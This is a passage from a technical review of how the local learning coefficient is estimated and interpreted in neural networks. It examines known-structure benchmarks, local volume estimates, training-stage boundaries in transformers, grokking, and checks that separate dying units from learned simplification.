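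This is because the two formulas let different weights vary. The memorising formula freezes the incoming weights and counts only the outgoing ones, whereas the generalising formula counts both. The memorising value is therefore a weight-restricted LLC for one layer, not a baseline for the whole network. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalising solution may effectively use only some of its units, which would lower its λ. It would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units to fall below the memorising maximum, and their finding that the final estimate grows in proportion to width does not suggest that the number of units used is small and fixed. Their evidence that λ falls comes from sampled estimates during training.

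Random labels also serve as a control in grokking research that doesn't measure the LLC. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses them to measure how memorisation depends on model size, and compares learning timescales to predict the size at which grokking begins. The networks it trains on random labels would also be suitable baselines for LLC estimates, provided they have reached a minimum or the estimate uses a behavioural loss.

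### Tasks of known structure

When researchers choose the structure, they can check an estimate against its theoretical value. The main example is deep linear networks, which Hitchcock and Hoogland use as a benchmark. Lakkapragada ran a smaller version, in which a 100-dimensional input passes through two matrices joined at width r. The theoretical value is ½ · r(200 − r). Over 20 values of r, the estimates followed a quadratic curve whose linear and quadratic coefficients were about 13% and 14% smaller than the theoretical ones. The estimates therefore tracked the structure well but were somewhat low.

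Polynomial regression was a harder test. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients and no redundancy, so λ is (k + 1)/2. For degrees up to 1,000, Lakkapragada's estimates fell below this value, and fell further when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients, so the low estimates cannot be explained by different polynomials agreeing on the restricted inputs, as Lakkapragada suggests they can. Low curvature is a more likely cause. For inputs uniform between −½ and ½, the coefficient of x²⁰ has a curvature of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far below any practical threshold for the sampler. The experiments also used only 500 samples, which cannot constrain a thousand coefficients. Without knowing the true λ, a reader could easily have mistaken these low estimates for hidden structure.

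*estimating effective dimensionality of mnist models* varies the difficulty of a real task in steps. It reports estimates for a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with about 120,000 parameters. Each network was trained separately on nine versions of MNIST, from two digit classes up to all ten, with the same number of examples each time. The estimate, averaged over five runs, rose linearly with the number of classes and was usually lower for the convolutional network. However, the sampler gave negative or very high values when its settings did not suit how far a model had converged. If networks converge less fully with more classes, that could explain part of the trend.

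### Estimating the volume instead of the exponent

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of the low-loss region directly. They define a network's local volume as the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution would behave almost like the trained network. The average KL divergence between the two networks' outputs must stay below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. Like the behavioural loss, this divergence is zero at w*, so the method works at any checkpoint and needs no pull towards w*.

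The neighbourhood contains only points that a straight line from w* can reach without crossing the cutoff. To measure it, they

1. draw a random direction from w*,
2. find by binary search how far the weights can move before the divergence reaches the cutoff,
3. integrate the initialization density along that line, giving more weight to distant points because a cone widens as it extends, and
4. average over directions.

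Using the initialization density keeps the result finite, since a weight attached to a pixel that is always black could otherwise move without limit.

In millions of dimensions, a few very long directions contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from the Adam optimizer's running averages of squared gradients. The resulting volume estimate is unbiased but typically far too low. It is unlikely to be much too high, because a positive quantity exceeds ten times its mean at most a tenth of the time. So when two sampling schemes disagree, the larger estimate is the more accurate.

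Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to a network with 4,810 parameters trained on handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store a single-precision weight. Either the true volume is much larger, or the initialization distribution describes trained weights poorly. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

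#### The poisoned classifier

The image classifier supplies a trained baseline similar in purpose to random labels. A second copy of the network had an extra term in its loss that encouraged errors on a separate "poison" set. This copy still reached a low training loss but generalised worse. Its local volume was larger than the first copy's for much of training, but smaller by the end. The crossover came at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged. The difference in volume appeared on held-out images and on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

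This is good evidence that the measurement can distinguish two solutions of the same architecture, but it does not show that they differ in λ, because curvature affects the volume but not the exponent. In a bowl with 3.4 million parameters, quadrupling every curvature would divide the volume by 10 to the power of about a million and leave λ unchanged.

#### A slope fixed by the sampling

In principle, varying the cutoff reveals the exponent. When Scherlis and Belrose did this, log volume rose with log cutoff at a slope of about d/2, the value for a network with no degeneracy. They suggest that the KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian density may hide the flat directions. But the symmetries of attention heads leave the outputs unchanged, so a transformer's true exponent must be below d/2 under the KL divergence too.

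The sampling itself can produce such a slope. Consider the loss w₁² in two parameters, with w₂ free to vary between −1 and 1. The area where the loss is below ε is proportional to √ε. Along a typical direction, though, the distance to the cutoff is proportional to √ε, so the area estimated from that direction is proportional to ε. The correct scaling comes from directions within an angle of about √ε of the flat axis, which make up only 0.6% of all directions when ε = 0.0001. In a large network, such directions are far too rare to appear among even 1,000 samples. Nearly every sampled direction includes some steep component, so the estimate scales as ε^(d/2) whatever the degeneracy.

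#### Local volume over training

Local volume also fell as Pythia 31M trained, quickly at first and then smoothly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' rank fell during training too, but this suggests the opposite trend, because a lower rank means more degeneracy while a smaller volume suggests a more complex network. The two results come from different networks and need not conflict. Steeper curvature and growth in the weights both reduce the volume without affecting the rank, the latter because the initialization distribution assigns less density to large weights. Doubling the typical size of the weights in a network with 31 million parameters would by itself lower the volume estimate by about 20 million orders of magnitude.

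## Following changes across checkpoints

An untrained network differs from the trained one in almost every weight, so many things can explain a difference in λ between them. Two checkpoints from the same run are much closer to each other, with the same architecture and dataset and most of their training history in common. When λ changes between them, researchers know when in training the change happened and can look for what else changed in the network at that time.

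### The procedure

1. Fix the data and the sampler's settings, and use the same minibatches and random noise at every checkpoint.
2. Estimate λ at many checkpoints.
3. Smooth the resulting curve and mark its plateaus and turning points.
4. Compare these points with measures of behaviour and mechanism that do not depend on λ.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this procedure to divide training into stages. They fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process and took its slope against the logarithm of the training step t. A stage boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where its size reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. Using log t instead of t doesn't move the points where the slope is zero, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, but it does affect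 which near-plateaus fall within the tolerance. The checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing also affect the boundaries, so researchers should make all of these choices before looking at the other measures.

Settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues also check them on a subset of early checkpoints. Reusing the same noise across checkpoints reduces the error in the difference between two estimates. If the sampling errors at two checkpoints have equal variance and correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of a single estimate, or 0.45 times when ρ is 0.9. An unrepresentative set of minibatches can still cause errors across the whole curve.

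### What a difference cancels

Write the estimate at checkpoint t as λₜ + bₜ, where bₜ is its bias. The difference between two checkpoints is then

(λ₂ − λ₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

If the bias is the same at both, it cancels, and the change is correct even though neither value is.

The contributions of generic symmetries also cancel when comparing two checkpoints. The number of parameters d is fixed during training, so when λ changes, the shortfall d/2 − λ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A symmetry of dimension g contributes g/2 to the shortfall at both checkpoints, provided it moves the weights freely at both. This condition can fail when weights reach zero, as it does for an attention head whose query-key product loses rank.

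Other influences change during training and so do not cancel.

- **Dying units.** A unit that contributed to λ at one checkpoint may contribute nothing at the next.
- **Weight scale.** Weight growth can raise the estimate by making the curvature steeper, even when λ stays the same.
- **Distance from a minimum.** The estimate is too low while the loss can still fall nearby, and it rises as training closes that gap.

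Using a behavioural loss removes the last problem, because every checkpoint is a minimum of its own behavioural loss. The curve then shows how tightly the data constrain the weights that produce each checkpoint's function, and it may differ from the curve for the training loss.

Most published curves use the training loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they call the theoretical reason an open problem. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) offers a partial explanation. A checkpoint that is not a minimum of the full loss may be close to a minimum of an "effective potential", which includes only the patterns in the data that the network has learned so far. If this is right, the relevant loss changes as the network learns, so a difference between estimates at two checkpoints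 reflects changes in both the loss and its geometry.

### A unit that comes to life

In the toy model of superposition, we can calculate the change in λ exactly. The model is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases, so the model has d = 18 parameters.

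Each column of W is a point in the plane that represents one input. In the solution called the 5-gon, five columns form a regular pentagon and the sixth is zero, with a negative bias. In the 6-gon, all six columns form a regular hexagon. Rotating the figure never changes the output, so at most 17 of the 18 parameters can matter. All 17 matter in the 6-gon, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth column's two coordinates and its bias also have no effect, so λ = 14/2 = 7. These three parameters start to affect the output when the model moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which raises λ by 3/2.

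In the 5-gon, the three free parameters belong to the sixth output, which is a dead unit because it is zero on every input. Chen and colleagues also give values for an intermediate solution with a positive sixth bias.

| Solution | Sixth output | λ | d/2 − λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | zero on every input | 7 | 2 | 0.0687 |
| 5-gon with positive bias | always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.0618 |
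| 6-gon | depends on the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.0482 |

The rotation accounts for 0.5 of the shortfall in every row, so it cancels in the differences. The intermediate solution has the same λ as the 6-gon, although it has learned only the sixth input's average value, 1/12. A rise of 3/2 therefore shows only that the sixth output now constrains its weights. The loss shows whether the network has learned to represent the sixth input or only its average.

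When Chen and colleagues trained the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they often saw the loss fall in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps at the same times. They call these "opposing staircases". When λ rises in this model, the network's performance usually improves too.

### A unit that fades out

The reverse happens in the four-unit network. Suppose unit 4 starts with a nonzero outgoing weight a₄ and incoming weights (2, −1), while units 1 and 2 compute the target and unit 3 is dead. Under behavioural loss, each of the three live units adds 1 to λ, so λ = 3. When a₄ reaches zero, unit 4's incoming weights no longer affect the output, and λ falls to 5/2. If those weights then move to (−1, −1), the unit stops firing, so a₄ no longer affects the output either, and λ falls to 2.

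The first fall comes at the end of a change in the function, in which the network stops adding a₄ ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) to the correct answer. The function is the same before and after the second fall, as are the training loss and the effect of ablating any unit.

The loss gradient could not cause the second fall, because it is zero for unit 4's incoming weights once a₄ is zero. Weight decay could cause a similar fall by shrinking those weights towards zero. At zero, λ is also 2, because a quarter of the possible small changes to the weights leave the unit dead and a₄ free to vary.

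A sampler's estimate would not drop sharply at either fall. With the other weights fixed, the curvature for turning unit 4's boundary is about 0.81a₄². With nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, this curvature equals the sampler's threshold when a₄ is about 0.11, so the direction has lost half its contribution before a₄ reaches zero. At these settings, the second fall lowers the expected estimate by only 0.13, as deleting unit 4 did. The estimate can therefore change gradually even when λ changes abruptly.

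### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the procedure to two transformers. One was a language model with two attention-only layers and about 3 million weights. Wang and colleagues later used the same architecture to study individual heads. The other transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each input contained several examples (x, y) generated by a random linear rule with noise, and the network had to infer the rule and predict the next y.

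The plateaus divided each run into five stages, LM1–LM5 for the language model and LR1–LR5 for the regression model. The LLC estimate fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4.

| Stage | Training steps | Changes in other measures |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions come to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
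| LM3 (falls) | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer induction heads form, and predictions late in a text improve |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | none found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | predictions shrink towards zero, the best guess without the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | the model learns to use the examples |
| LR3 (falls) | 40,000–126,000 | predictions for unusually large inputs get worse, and many weights of the last normalization layer go to zero |
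| LR4 (falls) | 126,000–320,000 | the loss of normalization weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | none found |

The evidence is strongest for the early stages. Near the end of LM1, the language model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of token pairs, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Hoogland and colleagues also removed the model's position information at each checkpoint. This had almost no effect before the boundary between LM1 and LM2 but raised the loss after it.

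The boundary between LM3 and LM4 has less support. Attention to the previous token increased during both stages, and the heads that later form the induction circuit had already begun to read each other's output in LM2. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall in LM3, but did not test this. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which summarizes the five stages, still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

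Five runs with different random seeds gave similar divisions. Every language model passed through LM1–LM4, although LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. Every regression model passed through LR1–LR5. A one-layer language model finished learning token pairs at step 900, like the two-layer model, but this was its second boundary rather than its first. Its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

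In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, both measures fell while the LLC estimate kept rising, so the estimate was not just reflecting curvature in the steepest directions. This does not establish that it tracked λ, since a count of directions whose curvature exceeds a fixed threshold can also rise while total curvature falls.

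#### Why the estimate falls in LR3 and LR4

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the vanishing normalization weights explain part of the fall in LR3 and LR4. Each of these weights multiplies one channel of the residual stream before that channel enters the next layer. If a normalization weight and the channel's bias are both zero, the next layer's weights for that channel have no effect.

λ falls further when more weights read the channel. Suppose m weights u₁, …, u_m read a channel with gain g, and each affects the output independently. While g is nonzero, the output depends on the m products g·uⱼ, which add m/2 to λ. When g reaches zero and the reading weights stay nonzero, only g still has a first-order effect, and the contribution drops to ½. λ therefore falls by (m − 1)/2 for each gain that vanishes.

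In LR3, the collapse was strongest in the last normalization layer. The model's prediction is a single number, so only one reading weight per channel matters there (m = 1), and the formula gives no fall in λ. Even if the gain g and the reading weight u both reach zero, the loss behaves like (gu)², which still has λ = ½. The true λ could fall only through effects on earlier weights, or through the earlier normalization layers, where each channel has many reading weights.

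The estimate can fall without any of this. Hoogland and colleagues' settings for the regression model weight the loss and the pull equally, which puts the curvature threshold at 1. The expected contribution of a standardized channel is then 0.40 when g = u = 1 and 0.02 when g = u = 0.1. The collapse of the last layer could therefore lower the estimate substantially without changing λ.

The regression model used neither weight decay nor dropout, so no explicit penalty drove these weights to zero. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the collapse as a bias of training toward simpler solutions. They also note that their argument about λ requires weights that are exactly zero, and that other causes may contribute to the fall. The title of this preprint states that degeneracy drives development, but they leave establishing a causal link to future work. The title of the version in *Transactions on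 Machine Learning Research* replaces "Drives" with "and".

### A boundary that moved

When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-model estimates on a range of datasets, most of the curves looked like vertically shifted copies of the original. The main exception was the fall in LM3, which flattened out on some datasets and on the others ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500.

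Wang and colleagues had also raised nβ from 23 to 30. They think this is a more likely cause than the choice of data, but they did not test it by changing nβ alone. The strength of the pull, γ, may also have changed. Wang and colleagues used 200, while Hoogland and colleagues give 100 in their text and 200 in a list of settings, so the threshold γ/(nβ) could have risen or fallen.

A change in β could plausibly cause such a shift. *Modes of Sequence Models* points out that raising β makes the estimate count rarer token pairs, because their effect on the loss is weaker. A pattern that the network is still learning would then enter the estimate at a different point in training. The start of LM3 shifted by 1,000 steps, which is half the length of the original stage. Whatever the cause, a boundary should be reported as a range, found by recomputing the curve at several values of nβ and γ.

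### A peak during grokking

Grokking is a natural test for these curves because training accuracy stays constant while the solution changes. Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC through grokking in networks with 1,024 hidden units that learned addition modulo 53. Each network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible input pairs, and the main result is an average over 100 random seeds.

The estimate rose to a peak after the networks had fitted the training data. It then declined while validation accuracy increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only training data, so the validation set did not affect when they peaked or declined. Similar curves appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays. Higher learning rates led to lower peaks and a smaller average gap between training and validation accuracy.

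Cullen and colleagues take the decline in the LLC estimate as evidence that grokking leads to a simpler solution. During the transition, however, the Hessian trace rose and fell with the estimate, so ordinary curvature could account for that part of the curve. Only after both accuracies had levelled off did the two diverge, with the estimate still falling and the trace starting to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the remaining directions became steeper.

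Their sampler settings also allow an explanation based on curvature. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, which gives a threshold of about 0.17. With a step size of 10⁻⁴ and 700 steps per chain, counting one step per draw, a direction at the threshold would reach only about half of its final contribution by the end of the chain. Distance from a minimum is less of a concern after memorisation, because squared error cannot go below zero and so this bias is at most 30 times the training loss.

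Dying units could also produce the decline. Cullen and colleagues' formula for generalising solutions adds 79 to λ for each unit in use when p = 53. If weight decay removed 100 units, λ would fall by 7,900 under this formula, whether or not the remaining units had changed.

That formula assumes that every change in the network's function changes its outputs on the training data, which is not true here. About 1,124 examples with 53 outputs each give roughly 59,500 independent numbers once the mean is removed, so half the rank of the Hessian is at most about 29,800 at an exact solution. Each unit can contribute up to 158 independent changes, so 377 units could be enough to reach that limit. While more units than that are alive, some could die without lowering the rank on the training data, although the loss of curvature could still lower the estimate. Counting the live units at each checkpoint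 would show how much of the decline coincides with units dying.

### Matching after the fact

The main objection to stage curves is that researchers first find a boundary and then look for something that happened near it. A training run contains many changes, so someone who tries enough measures will usually find a match.

A rough calculation shows how easily matches can occur by chance. If an event counts as a match when it falls within a factor of 1.25 of any of the language model's four boundaries, the matching windows cover about 26% of the run between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale. An event at a random point on that scale would match about a quarter of the time, and with ten unrelated measures, the chance of at least one match is 95%. The measures were not chosen at random, since earlier work had already identified token pairs, previous-token heads and induction heads as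 important. But Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after locating the boundaries, and did not estimate how many matches to expect by chance.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a control that would suit this problem, although it does not study the LLC. To test whether several measures of a language model change together, it shifts each one in time by a separate random amount, which preserves the shape of each curve but breaks the alignment between them. If the LLC boundaries match behavioural changes no better than the shifted curves do, the match is not evidence of a connection. With only a few boundaries per run, the test would have little power unless it combined several seeds.

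One partial reply to the objection is that Chen and colleagues calculated λ for the toy model before looking for transitions. In Bayesian learning with n samples, a solution with loss L is favoured when nL + λ log n is small, so a more accurate solution with higher λ should take over once n is large enough. If we leave out constant terms and use their noise model, the 6-gon should overtake the 5-gon at about 1,000 samples. They found the predicted kind of transition when they sampled from the posterior. This is a real prediction, but it concerns the number of samples in Bayesian learning. The opposing staircases support, but do not prove, the further hypothesis that SGD follows the same transitions over training time.

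Wang and colleagues also used restricted estimates to make predictions about one head's role in code and about a circuit for nested brackets, which they then confirmed with ablations. These predictions were about what components do, not when a future transition would occur. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) likewise derives predictions from singular learning theory about the stages of development as a whole, then tests them in networks trained by ordinary optimizers.

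Another approach defines the stages without λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent that learns to find a short path through a grid. The phases are plateaus in regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, during which the agent's behaviour stays much the same. The LLC estimate for the first phase was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds. Estimates for the same behaviour were therefore fairly consistent across runs, although the 20% spread would hide small differences between phases.

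Answering the objection directly would require a new run. Researchers could choose the settings, smoothing and behavioural measures on one seed, publish the boundaries for a second seed, and only then measure the second seed's behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues already have five seeds with similar curves, so this would need little new method. The test would be most informative for LM3, where the estimate falls for reasons that are not yet settled.

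### Learned simplification or dying units

Even a well-predicted fall in λ may come from units that stopped working. In the four-unit network, some checks distinguish this kind of fall from one caused by learned structure. Each entry in the table gives λ under behavioural loss before and after the event.

| Check | a₄ reaches zero | Unit 4 then stops firing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3 → 5/2 | 5/2 → 2 |
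| Idle units deleted at each checkpoint | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Unit 4's original incoming weights restored | 3 → 5/2 | 5/2 → 5/2 |

Deleting idle units removes the second fall, so that fall came only from the unit dying. Deletion also makes the first fall larger, because it removes the ½ that unit 4 still contributes to λ after being disconnected. Deletion alone can therefore exaggerate a change when a unit stops affecting the output, so both rows are worth reporting.

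A more direct test is to restore the units that died between two checkpoints by setting their outgoing weights to zero in the later network and copying back their incoming weights from the earlier one. This leaves the outputs on the data unchanged. If the fall in λ shrinks, the death of those units caused at least part of it. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers may have altered the units' inputs, so one should check that the restored units fire again.

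A simplification that involves no idle units passes these checks. For example, if unit 4's boundary moved to match unit 1's and both units fired on the same side, λ would fall from 3 to 7/3, and there would be no idle units to delete or restore. The two units' activations would also become proportional, which would be independent evidence that their boundaries had come to match.

In larger networks, weight scale and the threshold can still make the estimate fall as if the network had simplified, so the fall should also persist at several values of nβ/γ and after units or heads are rescaled to a common scale. A comparison run on random labels, with the same optimizer and number of steps, shows how far the estimate falls when there is no rule to learn. Training without weight decay is a weaker control, because the regression model lost its normalization weights even without it. Replacing ReLU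 with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, prevents dead units but also changes the architecture. If the fall disappears in the leaky network, that suggests but does not prove that dead units caused it.
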